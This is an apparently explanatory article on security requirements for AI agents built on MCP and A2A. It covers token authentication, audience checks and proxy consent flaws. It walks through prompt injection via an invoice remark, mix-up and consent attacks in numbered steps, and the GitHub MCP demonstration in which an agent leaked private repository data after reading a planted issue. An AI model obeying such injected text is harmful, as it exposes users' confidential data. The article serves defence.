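# Security requirements for AI agents built on MCP and A2A: authentication, least privilege, data privacy, isolation and auditability

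## How MCP and A2A connect agents, and what must be secured

An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or booking a delivery, and carries them out through tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that agents use to connect to outside tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that they use to hand work to other agents. Both protocols define the format of messages, so a tool or agent from one company can work with software from another without custom code for each pair.

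Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, as that foundation announced in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. The current versions are MCP revision 2026-07-28, named for its release date, and A2A 1.0, whose text froze on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026).

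MCP and A2A are both in wide use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, a fourfold rise within the year, and over 950 MCP servers in the directory for its assistant Claude. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, as do the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and AWS. The download and organisation counts don't measure how many agents are deployed, because an automated build can download the same kit many times a day and an organisation can support a standard without running it.

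### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose an employee asks a desktop assistant how much the company paid Harlow Paper, a supplier, in November. The assistant is the host, the application that runs the model and manages its connections. The host contains one Model Context Protocol (MCP) client for each MCP server, which is a local or remote program that offers tools and data. The *Architecture* section of the MCP specification (2026) assigns these roles and has the host keep the conversation, control which connections exist and enforce the user's consent.

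To find out which tools are available, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, text description and input schema (a formal statement of the arguments it accepts). The host gives the model this information along with the employee's question. The model then proposes a structured call, such as `search_invoices` with a particular supplier and month. The host has not yet sent the call and can still refuse it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a person should always be able to deny a call, and the client should show the user the arguments before sending them. In the specification, "should" marks a recommendation, so a host that skips both steps can still be a valid MCP host.

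If the call goes ahead, the client sends it as a JSON-RPC message. JSON-RPC is a convention for calling a function in another program: the caller sends the function's name and arguments as structured text, with a number that lets it match the reply to the request. To a remote server, the message looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer [access token]
Content-Type: application/json
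Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_invoices

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_invoices",
    "arguments": { "supplier": "Harlow Paper", "month": "2026-11" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "DeskAssistant", "version": "3.1" },
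      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the request, looks up the invoices in the company's accounting database, and replies under the same number:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "2 invoices, total EUR 4,180" }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds this text to the model's context, and the model either writes an answer or proposes another call. If the server needs more input before it can finish the call, such as a confirmation, it returns `input_required` instead of `complete`, along with its questions. The client then repeats the original call with the answers attached.

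The `clientInfo` field in the request identifies the client, but the sender fills it in and nothing in the protocol verifies it. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises developers not to base security decisions on it. Servers that require proof of identity use the token in the `Authorization` header. Two other headers repeat the method and the tool name from the body so that gateways, which sit between agents and servers to authenticate, filter and record requests, don't have to parse the body. A caller could name a permitted tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body, so the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to compare the headers with the body and reject the request if they differ.

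Each message is also self-contained. In earlier revisions, the client and server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier for the client to repeat in later requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both as removed. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must not rely on earlier requests over the same connection to identify the client. Operators wanted this change mainly for scaling, since any copy of a server can now answer any request. The security consequence is that a server cannot check a caller once and trust the connection afterwards.

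Some servers still have to remember things between calls, such as a half-finished expense claim. These servers issue a state handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. If the server authenticates its users, it should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. Otherwise, anyone who learns the handle can open the claim.

### Local and remote servers

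The invoice server above is remote and accepts HTTP requests at a web address. Many MCP servers instead run on the user's own machine. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines a transport for this in which the client starts the server as a process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, one per line and without headers. MCP's authorization framework covers only HTTP, so a stdio server takes its credentials from its environment, often as a long-lived key that someone has put in a configuration file.

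A local server normally runs with the rights of the user who started the host, so it can open anything that user can open unless it runs in a sandbox (an environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach). A remote server has no such access to the user's disk, but it receives everything in the arguments and may serve many tenants (separate customers or organisations) from one installation.

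The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends using a local server for private data to reduce leakage. This is sound advice for preventing leakage through a third party, but it puts the server's code on the organisation's own machines, so the NSA also recommends sandboxing and filtering outgoing connections.

### One A2A task, from Agent Card to result

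The employee now notices that Harlow Paper has charged twice for one delivery, and asks the assistant to get the invoice corrected. The supplier runs its own agent. Google designed A2A for cases like this, where one agent delegates work to another. MCP covers tool use, and the same program often uses both protocols.

The assistant first fetches the supplier's Agent Card, a JSON document at a fixed path on the supplier's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card lists the agent's skills, the authentication methods it accepts, and its addresses in order of preference. Each address has a specified message format (JSON-RPC, gRPC or plain HTTP with JSON), and the assistant uses the first one it supports. Ghumare stresses that anyone should be able to read the card, but the address that accepts work should require authentication. A public card can also be false, so version 1.0 supports signed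 cards.

Next the client calls `SendMessage` with a description of the problem. The supplier's agent opens a task, the unit of work in A2A, with an identifier and a status that moves from submitted to working. The task can pause if the agent needs more information or further authorization, and it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. By default the call returns only when the task ends or pauses, which suits a five-second job. For longer work the client asks for an immediate return, then polls with `GetTask`, keeps a stream open, or registers a web address to which the supplier's agent posts updates. The completed task contains an artifact, here the corrected invoice, which the host passes to the model much as it would a tool result.

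The buyer does not see what the supplier's agent did in between. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle opaque execution. Agents cooperate based on the capabilities they declare and do not have to reveal their plans or tools. Competitors could hardly work together without it, but it means the buyer cannot tell from the protocol which model read the complaint, which MCP servers that model called, or whether the supplier's agent passed the data on to a third agent.

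### The trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights or owners, so the receiver has to check what arrives. The invoice example contains five of them.

The host must establish who the user is and what that person has agreed to. Any text the host gives the model can shape the model's next proposal, and the host may reject any proposal. The host and an MCP server often have different owners. The arguments sent to the server may be untrustworthy because a model wrote them, and the tool descriptions and results sent to the host may be untrustworthy because the server's operator or a third party wrote them. The downstream service, in this case the accounting database, receives the server's credentials and cannot tell which employee is making the request unless the server passes that information on. The remote agent is the furthest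 removed from the user and has its own model, servers and owner.

Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, the host should keep servers apart, so that no server can read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The model is the weak point in this separation because results from all the connected servers can end up in the same context, and the model can copy something from one server into the arguments for another. The NSA describes the same path, in which servers with no direct connection can still receive information that the client shares too freely.

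### Why the model cannot be a security boundary

A capable model will usually comply if it is told to keep price lists confidential, but two attacks show why it can't be relied on to do the checking.

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads data containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose somebody has written in the remarks field of the invoice from Harlow Paper that any AI assistant reading it should send the buyer's price list to an outside address. The employee asked only for a total, but the server returns the remark with the rest of the invoice, the host adds it to the context, and the model may propose sending the list. No component has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The model receives the employee's question, the tool descriptions and the remark as one run of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts it should follow as instructions. Training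 makes models less likely to follow such text, but an attacker can keep rewording it. The result of a permission check does not depend on the wording.

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate access rights for someone who lacks them. For example, the invoice server might log in to the accounting database with one account that can read every department's records. If a marketing employee asks the assistant for the legal department's invoices, the server passes on the query and the database returns the records, even though the employee could not have opened them directly. This can happen without any model misbehaving, because the server doesn't check the request against the employee's own rights.

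The two attacks combine easily. Whoever wrote the remark on the invoice has no right to the price list, but the agent does, and the injected text makes the agent act as the deputy. The dependable defence is therefore enforced outside the model. If the agent isn't permitted to read price lists, or can't send anything to unknown addresses, the attack fails even when the model follows the injected text. A confirmation prompt can also stop the attack, provided that the employee reads it.

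### Access tokens, scopes and audience

Permissions of this kind are usually granted through an access token, a credential that the client sends with each request and that contains or refers to its bearer's permissions. MCP builds on OAuth, the framework behind most "allow this app to use your account" screens. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an authorization server establishes who the user is and what the user has granted, then issues the token. The MCP server checks the token and also applies its own rules. Each token is limited by its scope and its audience. A scope is a named permission, such as `invoices:read`, and a token with only that scope should not allow its bearer to delete an invoice. The audience is the one service for which the authorization server issued the token. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require servers to check the audience, so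 a payroll server must refuse a token meant for the invoice server. The rules also forbid a server to accept a client's token and pass it through to another service.

### Five requirements

Little of this happens by itself. The Model Context Protocol's own statement of principles asks hosts to obtain explicit consent before they expose user data or invoke any tool, and then concedes that the protocol cannot enforce this. The work falls to whoever builds and deploys the agent, and it comes down to five requirements:

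1. Authentication means that every request carries proof of who sent it and on whose behalf. *Who is asking?*
2. Least privilege means that each user, client and agent holds only the permissions its present task needs. *What may this caller do?*
3. Data privacy means that personal and confidential data reach only the people and services entitled to them, even where several tenants share a server. *Who gets to see this?*
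4. Isolation means that each program runs where it can reach only the files, processes and networks it needs. *If this program turns against us, how far does the damage go?*
5. Auditability means that a protected record, the audit trail, links each action to the identities and permissions behind it. *Who did what, and under whose authority?*

The charter of the MCP project's Security Interest Group uses similar categories, listing admission and identity, caller governance, runtime behaviour, interception and enforcement, and auditability as layers of attack surface. It doesn't list data privacy as a separate layer, which is defensible because a leak generally starts with a failure in one of the others. Privacy still deserves separate treatment, because an agent with valid credentials and modest permissions can disclose data to the wrong reader.

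The requirements also depend on one another. A server that cannot distinguish between its callers cannot give them different permissions, and its log will show only the shared account. This is the main reason to think an organisation must design in all five before it deploys anything. To fix the invoice server, whose database account has unrestricted access, someone would have to change the server, the database permissions and the log format together while people are using them.

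In May 2026, writing about the previous revision of MCP, the NSA called for "reworking of the entire lifecycle", from protocol design to long-term monitoring, rather than patching these risks at individual interfaces. It also said that organisations can implement most of its recommendations with standard components such as reverse proxies, firewalls and sandboxes, many of which an operator can add to a running system. Both statements can be true only if some requirements are much harder to add late than others.

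Published incidents can help test the case for designing security in early. They give it considerable support when the operator had to take the service offline or rebuild how it assigned permissions and separated its customers' data, but little when a changed setting or a new filter fixed the problem.

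## Authentication: how an MCP client gets and uses a token

Most of the five requirements depend on authentication, but MCP launched without it. The first revision, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorization rules. MCP's maintainers added them in March 2025 and have revised them three times since, mostly to fix faults in the March design.

MCP's documents call these rules authorization, although they also cover authentication, which establishes who is calling. *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025) points out that OAuth, the underlying framework, does not specify how users log in. The authorization server may require a password, a hardware key or a company login. The MCP server receives only the resulting token and relies on the authorization server to identify the user.

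### How the rules developed

The March 2025 rules adopted OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines the OAuth 2.0 standard with later security advice. To find the authorization server, a client removed the path from the MCP server's address and looked for a metadata file at the root of the same domain. If it found none, it used the paths `/authorize`, `/token` and `/register` on that domain. The Model Context Protocol formally allowed a separate authorization server, but Parecki argued in April that this search rule effectively forced every MCP server to act as its own authorization server. A team that only wanted to offer an invoice search therefore also had to run logins and issue tokens. The March rules also required servers to validate tokens but did not mention the audience.

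The June 2025 revision fixed both faults. It made the MCP server an OAuth resource server, which checks tokens but doesn't have to issue them, and gave it a document for naming its authorization server. Clients now had to state which server they wanted a token for, "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The revision also required servers to refuse tokens issued for other services and forbade them to forward their clients' tokens.

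The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommended a new way to register clients, in which each client publishes a metadata document. Authorization servers usually expect developers to register applications in advance, which is impractical when any client may connect to any server. MCP had relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client sends its details to a public address and receives an ID. This method is defined in RFC 7591, one of the numbered technical documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Few authorization servers offered it. AuthZed, a vendor of permissions software, cites a test by Obsidian Security in which only 4 percent of 660 authorization endpoints did.

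The July 2026 revision mostly concerns clients that use several authorization servers. Such a client could send a login code or stored credential to the wrong server, so it must now check which server sent a response and store each server's credentials separately. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* lists the smaller problems the revision addresses. Some authorization servers had rejected desktop programs because of their local redirect addresses, and clients had improvised how to renew tokens, keep earlier permissions when requesting more, and find metadata.

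MCP's designers could have included most of these protections in the first revision. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that every refinement in the July revision had been familiar in OAuth deployments for years. The same is true of much of the earlier work. The IETF published the standard for naming a token's intended server in 2020, and the one for checking which server answered in 2022. Only the standard for the document that names the authorization server was unavailable at the start, since it became an RFC in April 2025.

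### Finding the authorization server

Suppose the desktop assistant from the invoice example has never contacted the invoice server before. It sends its first request without a token, and the server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://invoices.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
                         scope="records:read"
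```

Status 401 means that the request needs a valid token. The header tells the client which scope to ask for and where to find the server's resource metadata, a JSON document whose format RFC 9728 defines. If the header has no such address, the client tries fixed paths on the server's domain. The document looks like this:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://invoices.example.com/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example.com"],
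  "scopes_supported": ["records:read"]
}
```

The client next fetches metadata from `login.example.com`, the authorization server that issues tokens for this MCP server. It tries the path that RFC 8414 reserves for OAuth, then the one for OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Either document lists the addresses for the login page and token requests, and the features the authorization server supports.

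The client must check the document's `issuer` field straight away. This field holds the authorization server's identifier, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires it to be identical to the identifier from which the client built the document's address. If a document fetched from `attacker.example` gives `honest.example` as its issuer, the client must discard it. Otherwise, the client would store the attacker's addresses under the honest server's name.

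The client learns all this from a server it has no reason to trust yet. A malicious server can name an authorization server that its own operator runs. It can also list addresses inside the client's internal network, a risk that falls under isolation.

### Identifying the client

The authorization server must identify the application requesting a token so that the user can see what they are approving. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets an order of preference for how clients identify themselves. A client uses a pre-registered ID if it has one, and otherwise a Client ID Metadata Document. Dynamic registration comes next, and as a last resort the client prompts the user to enter the details.

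With a metadata document, the client's ID is itself a web address, and the document is at that address:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://deskassistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "DeskAssistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The authorization server fetches the document and checks that `client_id` exactly matches the document's address. It also checks that the document lists the redirect address in the client's request, where the browser will go after login. An impostor can copy the name DeskAssistant, but can't add its own website to a list on DeskAssistant's domain. An authorization server can also restrict which domains it accepts, so a company can easily admit only clients it has approved.

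The check is weaker for desktop programs. They receive the redirect at an address on the user's own machine, such as `127.0.0.1` above, and another program on that machine can present the same client ID and listen at the same address. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves. It requires the authorization server to display the redirect hostname and recommends an extra warning where every redirect address is local. As Dissanayaka (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, a metadata document identifies a client without prior enrolment but does not authenticate a particular running copy. A client hosted on a company's own servers can authenticate itself by signing its token requests with a private key. A desktop program can't usefully do this with one shared key, because every user would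 have a copy.

Dynamic registration has a worse version of the same problem. Parecki notes that its endpoint has to be public, so anyone can create a client that can't be traced to a developer. The IETF draft standard for metadata documents (2026) also cites the work of managing client records and removing inactive clients. MCP deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026, but its deprecation policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so operators will still encounter it.

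A client that stores registered credentials must record which issuer created them and never send them to another authorization server. If the MCP server switches to a new authorization server, the client has to register again. A client that uses a metadata document avoids re-registering, because any authorization server can fetch the document.

### Logging in and collecting the token

The assistant now opens the employee's browser at the authorization server, with its request in the address:

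```text
https://login.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fdeskassistant.example%2Fclient.json
  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2F127.0.0.1%3A3000%2Fcallback
  &scope=records%3Aread
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Finvoices.example.com%2Fmcp
  &code_challenge=[hash of the verifier]
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=[random value]
```

The employee logs in and approves the request. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the redirect address with an authorization code. The assistant exchanges the code for a token in a direct request to the server, so the token never passes through the browser. The `state` value comes back with the code, and the client should discard any response in which it is missing or differs from the value the client sent.

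The authorization code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE, RFC 7636) makes an intercepted code useless. Before the login, the client generates a long random string, the verifier, and puts only its SHA-256 hash in the request. The client sends the verifier itself when it exchanges the code for a token, and the authorization server hashes it and checks that the result matches the earlier hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the verifier, so a thief who has only the code and the hash can't get a token. MCP clients must use the SHA-256 method, `S256`, wherever they technically can, and must refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list PKCE support.

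The `resource` parameter, from RFC 8707, identifies the MCP server the client wants a token for. The client includes it in both the login request and the token request, whether or not the authorization server supports it. An authorization server that supports the parameter writes the MCP server's name into the token as the token's audience.

PKCE doesn't prevent a mix-up attack, in which the client itself sends the code to the wrong party. Suppose the assistant also uses a translation server whose authorization server belongs to an attacker. The employee begins a login there, and the attacker's server redirects the browser to the company's authorization server with the assistant's client ID. The employee sees a familiar page and approves. The code returns to the assistant, which still has the attacker's server on record for this login, so it sends the code and verifier there. The attacker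 can then redeem the code at the company's authorization server.

The July 2026 rules address it with RFC 9207, which has the authorization server add its issuer identifier to the response as `iss`. The client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser, and must compare `iss` with that record, character for character, before it sends the authorization code anywhere. In the example, the client expects the attacker's identifier but receives `https://login.example.com`, so it does not send the code.

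This defence has a gap, because the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* only recommends that authorization servers send `iss`. A client must reject a response without `iss` if the server metadata it has recorded advertises support for the field. In a mix-up attack, however, that metadata comes from the attacker, who will not advertise support. If the honest server also omits `iss`, the client may proceed and the attack works. The maintainers expect a future revision to make the field mandatory. Until then, an organisation has to make sure that its own authorization server sends it.

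### A token for one server, presented to another

The assistant redeems its code and receives a token. Many authorization servers issue tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed JSON documents that a server can check for itself. The contents of this one might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-4471",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com/mcp",
  "client_id": "https://deskassistant.example/client.json",
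  "scope": "records:read",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user, `aud` identifies the audience, and `exp` gives the expiry time, which here is 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. The assistant must never put the token in the web address.

Now suppose an attacker has taken over the invoice server. It receives a valid token with each call, and at 09:30 it presents this one to the company's payroll server, which uses the same authorization server and happens to use the same scope name. The two servers would reach these results:

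| Check | Value in the token | Invoice server | Payroll server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and issuer | `https://login.example.com` | Pass | Pass |
| Expiry | 10:00 UTC | Pass | Pass |
| Scope | `records:read` | Pass | Pass |
| Audience | `https://invoices.example.com/mcp` | Pass | Fail |

The payroll server rejects the token with a 401 because the token's audience is the invoice server's address instead of `https://payroll.example.com/mcp`. No other check would have stopped the request. The signature is valid, the employee is real, and the employee may well have the right to read their own payslip. Distinct scope names would have helped, but they are a local convention, and two teams can easily both choose `read`. MCP also forbids clients from sending a server any token that wasn't issued by that server's authorization server, but this rule doesn't help here because both servers use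 the same one.

Dissanayaka rates this failure, audience confusion, as the most common exploit in production and says it happens by default when nobody binds the token to an audience. To prevent it, the authorization server has to write the audience into the token, though according to MCP's rules some don't support this. The MCP server then has to check that the audience matches its own identifier. A general-purpose JWT library may check the signature and expiry but skip the audience unless someone configures it. A simple test before deployment is to send a valid token for one server to another, which should reject it.

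### Why a server must not forward its client's token

When the invoice server needs data from an accounting service, MCP forbids it from forwarding the assistant's token, a shortcut that MCP's documents call token passthrough. Forwarding would work only if one of the two skipped the audience check, because either the accounting service would have to accept a token issued for something else, or the invoice server would have to accept one issued for the accounting service.

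The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes the consequences. If a client can get a token that works directly at the accounting service, it can bypass the invoice server's rate limits and request filters. If the invoice server can't read its clients' tokens, it may be unable to tell the clients apart. The accounting service's log may also show the wrong source for requests. An attacker with a stolen token can extract data through the invoice server. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can reach the others. Before the ban existed, Parecki also warned against tokens that work at both an MCP server and the company's ordinary API.

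The invoice server should instead act as an OAuth client and obtain a separate token from the accounting service's authorization server. If it reaches the accounting service through a single account with full access, it complies with the ban but is still a confused deputy, because employees can use it to do things they aren't authorized to do themselves. To prevent this, the separate token must represent the particular employee, or the server must check the employee's rights before every call.

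### The consent attack on proxies

Obtaining a separate token creates another security weakness. Many MCP servers are proxies for an older service that has its own authorization server. Such a proxy often registers with that authorization server once, under a fixed client ID, while many MCP clients register with the proxy, so the older service treats them all as one application.

After an employee first approves the proxy, the older service may set a cookie in the browser so that it needn't ask again. An attacker can exploit this in five steps:

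1. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives a redirect address under the attacker's control.
2. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this new client.
3. The proxy forwards the browser to the older service under its usual client ID. The service finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
4. The proxy issues an authorization code for the attacker's client and sends it to the attacker's address.
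5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the older service through the proxy, as that employee.

The employee has only approved a different client, some time earlier. PKCE does not stop the attack, because the attacker started the login and knows the verifier. The token also passes the audience check, because it is meant for the proxy.

The missing control is consent for each client. Before the proxy forwards a user to the older service, it must check whether that user has approved this client and, if not, show its own consent page. The page must name the client, the permissions and the redirect address, and it must block other websites from embedding it invisibly to trick the user into clicking. The proxy must also match redirect addresses exactly, without wildcards.

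To link the steps of a login, the proxy stores a random `state` value and compares it with the one it receives when the browser returns. It must not store the value until the user has clicked to approve. If it stores the value when the approval page loads, an attacker can craft a request that skips the page and still passes the comparison. The value should work only once and expire within minutes.

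This control makes logging in less convenient. In April 2025, Parecki described authorization servers with no pages of their own as an attractive design for MCP, citing PayPal's new MCP server, which immediately redirected users to PayPal's existing login. Under the current rules, a proxy of that kind needs a consent page if it uses a fixed client ID and allows dynamic client registration. MCP's guidance ties the attack to dynamic registration, but a proxy that accepts metadata documents from any domain would seem to need the same page, because an attacker can publish a metadata document too.

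### Asking for more scopes

The assistant's token lets it read records. If the employee asks it to mark an invoice as disputed, the server answers with status 403, meaning that the token is valid but insufficient:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="records:write",
                         resource_metadata="https://invoices.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
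```

The client can then begin step-up authorization, a new login request for a token with more scopes. It requests the old and new scopes together, `records:read records:write`, because the server's response lists only what the current operation needs. The server should list all the missing scopes at once so that the user doesn't face several rounds of approval. The client should stop retrying after a few failed attempts. An agent working on its own behalf has no user to ask, so it may abort instead.

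Step-up lets a client start with narrow permissions and widen them when needed. In practice the permissions mostly grow, because each new request includes the earlier scopes and nothing in the procedure removes a scope when the job that needed it is over. If the first 401 response specifies no scope, the client asks for everything in `scopes_supported`. The operator should list only the minimum scopes for basic use there, because listing every scope gives every new client full access.

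Dissanayaka's deeper objection is that OAuth records consent at login, while an agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. The procedure establishes that a person granted the permission, but not that the agent had a good reason to ask for it. An agent that has followed an injected instruction can trigger a step-up request just as an uncompromised agent can, and the employee then sees a familiar page from a program they recognize.

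### Central approval by the employer

An employee who uses twenty servers faces twenty consent pages, and the security team has no control over the answers. When that employee leaves, somebody has to find and revoke twenty grants. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers add that an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension that they declared stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that already handles staff logins. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) traces the approach to the November 2025 revision, under the name Cross App Access.

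The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the exchange. The employee logs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant an ID token, a signed statement of who the employee is. When the assistant needs the invoice server, it sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. The identity provider checks company policy, such as which groups may use which servers, and issues or refuses the grant. If the grant is issued, the assistant sends it to the invoice server's authorization server, which checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and issues an ordinary access token. The employee sees no consent page after the first login.

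The identity provider therefore never issues the access token. Atlassian, one of the adopters, stresses that the resource's authorization server keeps control of access tokens. The invoice server still checks each token it receives, including the token's audience.

Central control also makes it simpler to change access when employees transfer or leave. The Agentic AI Foundation describes access that follows an employee's role and group memberships from hiring to leaving. According to MCP's documentation, revocation at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients, but this is true only of new tokens. A server that verifies tokens by their signature will keep accepting one it has already seen until it expires, so an organisation that wants fast revocation also needs short token lifetimes.

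The tradeoff with the extension is that employees no longer consent individually. An administrator can connect a mailbox server for a thousand employees without any of them seeing what the agent may read. This is arguably right for company data, since the company owns it, but a careless policy is far more damaging than one employee approving access without reading the details.

Adoption is still narrow. At launch, Okta was the only identity provider that supported the extension. The supporting clients were Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and seven server operators also supported it, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma. Under MCP policy, authorization extensions are never active by default, and the MCP interest group for this extension acknowledges that it is useful only when the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all work together.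 A company should test its own combination before relying on the extension.

### Stolen tokens and agents without a user

These checks apply only where an operator has enabled them. Authorization remains optional in MCP, so a remote server that accepts every request can still conform to the protocol. The rules don't cover local stdio servers, and other programs running as the same user can often read the credentials in those servers' environment.

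MCP's tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so even a server that makes every check cannot distinguish a thief from the rightful client. If someone copies the assistant's token from a log file at 09:20, they can read invoices until it expires at 10:00, and their requests will look like the employee's own. The audience check only prevents them from using the token on other servers.

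Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens to limit the damage from theft, and clients and servers must store tokens securely. A client may also hold a refresh token, which lets it get a new access token without another login whenever the old one expires. A stolen refresh token would stay useful for much longer than a stolen access token. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop programs, the authorization server must therefore rotate refresh tokens, issuing a new one at each use and invalidating the old one. If a thief and the client both try to use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails and reveals the theft.

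If tokens were sender-bound, a copied token, such as one taken from a log, would be useless on its own. The leading method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP, RFC 9449). Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens* explains that the authorization server binds the token to the client's public key, and the client must prove with each request that it holds the matching private key. DPoP doesn't stop malicious software that can use the key on the client's own machine, or an agent that misuses its own token after a prompt injection.

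DPoP is not yet part of MCP's authorization rules. In early 2026, a proposal to add it, SEP-1932, was under review, but MCP maintainers were not actively working on it. MCP's August 2026 roadmap gave it higher priority and included a commitment to finalise the specification and promote its use. An alternative called EPOP, a July 2026 draft at the IETF (2026), would extend the idea beyond HTTP and lists MCP as one of its uses. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official status as a standard.

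The Model Context Protocol's roadmap also covers agents that run with no user present. The authorization flow is designed for a person at a browser, but a growing share of callers are programs in a cloud data centre that start on a schedule or at another agent's request. An existing extension lets such a program log in as itself with OAuth client credentials, but according to the roadmap, many operators paste in a long-lived key instead. The usual result, described in an IETF draft on workload grants (2026), is that all the agents in an installation share one credential, because the person who creates an agent often has no authority to issue credentials. The receiving server then can't tell which agent acted.

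Workload identity would replace the shared key. The platform that starts an agent can identify the program and issue it a short-lived signed token as proof of its identity. An MCP authorization server that trusts the platform could exchange this for an access token, so nobody would need to store a permanent secret. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes building agent identity this way from existing standards, without a new protocol. The corresponding MCP proposal is SEP-1933. The August roadmap assigns it to a new working group on agent identity, together with ID-JAG and token exchange (RFC 8693). Token exchange is a standard way to trade one token for another, which an agent could use to pass narrower authority to a helper. The working group was still forming when the roadmap appeared, and organisations that deploy unattended agents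 now have to give each one its own credential without help from the core protocol.

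## Least privilege: the GitHub private-repository leak

An agent can also do damage with a valid token. On 26 May 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs published a demonstration in which an agent copied a user's private data from GitHub onto a page that anyone could read. The attacker had neither a stolen token nor access to the user's account.

### The demonstration

GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which is either public or private. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test user with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. The user had connected the assistant Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server.

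Playing the attacker, the researchers filed an issue on the public game, complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition and asking for details about the author from the author's other repositories. The user then made an ordinary request for the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, followed the attacker's issue. It read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public game. The pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

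The researchers had set up the account themselves, so no real user lost data. But the attack worked on a recent model with extensive safety training, and Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf injection detectors also missed it.

### Three valid requests

The agent sent three kinds of request, and GitHub had no reason to refuse any of them:

| Request | Valid token? | May the user do this? | Effect |
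|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issues on the public game | Yes | Yes, anyone may | Untrusted text reaches the model |
| Read the private repositories | Yes | Yes, as owner | Private data reaches the model |
| Open a pull request on the public game | Yes | Yes, as owner | Private data leaves |

Stricter authentication would not have helped, because the token was genuine and the agent presented it to the right service. Checking the user's own rights, the usual defence against a confused deputy, would not have helped either. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach private information because the server works on the user's account. Only the issue's author lacked the necessary rights, and he or she never sent the MCP server a request.

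The leak was possible because the agent had access to private data, was exposed to untrusted text, and could send data out. Willison's blog note on the demonstration, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three conditions would have stopped the leak.

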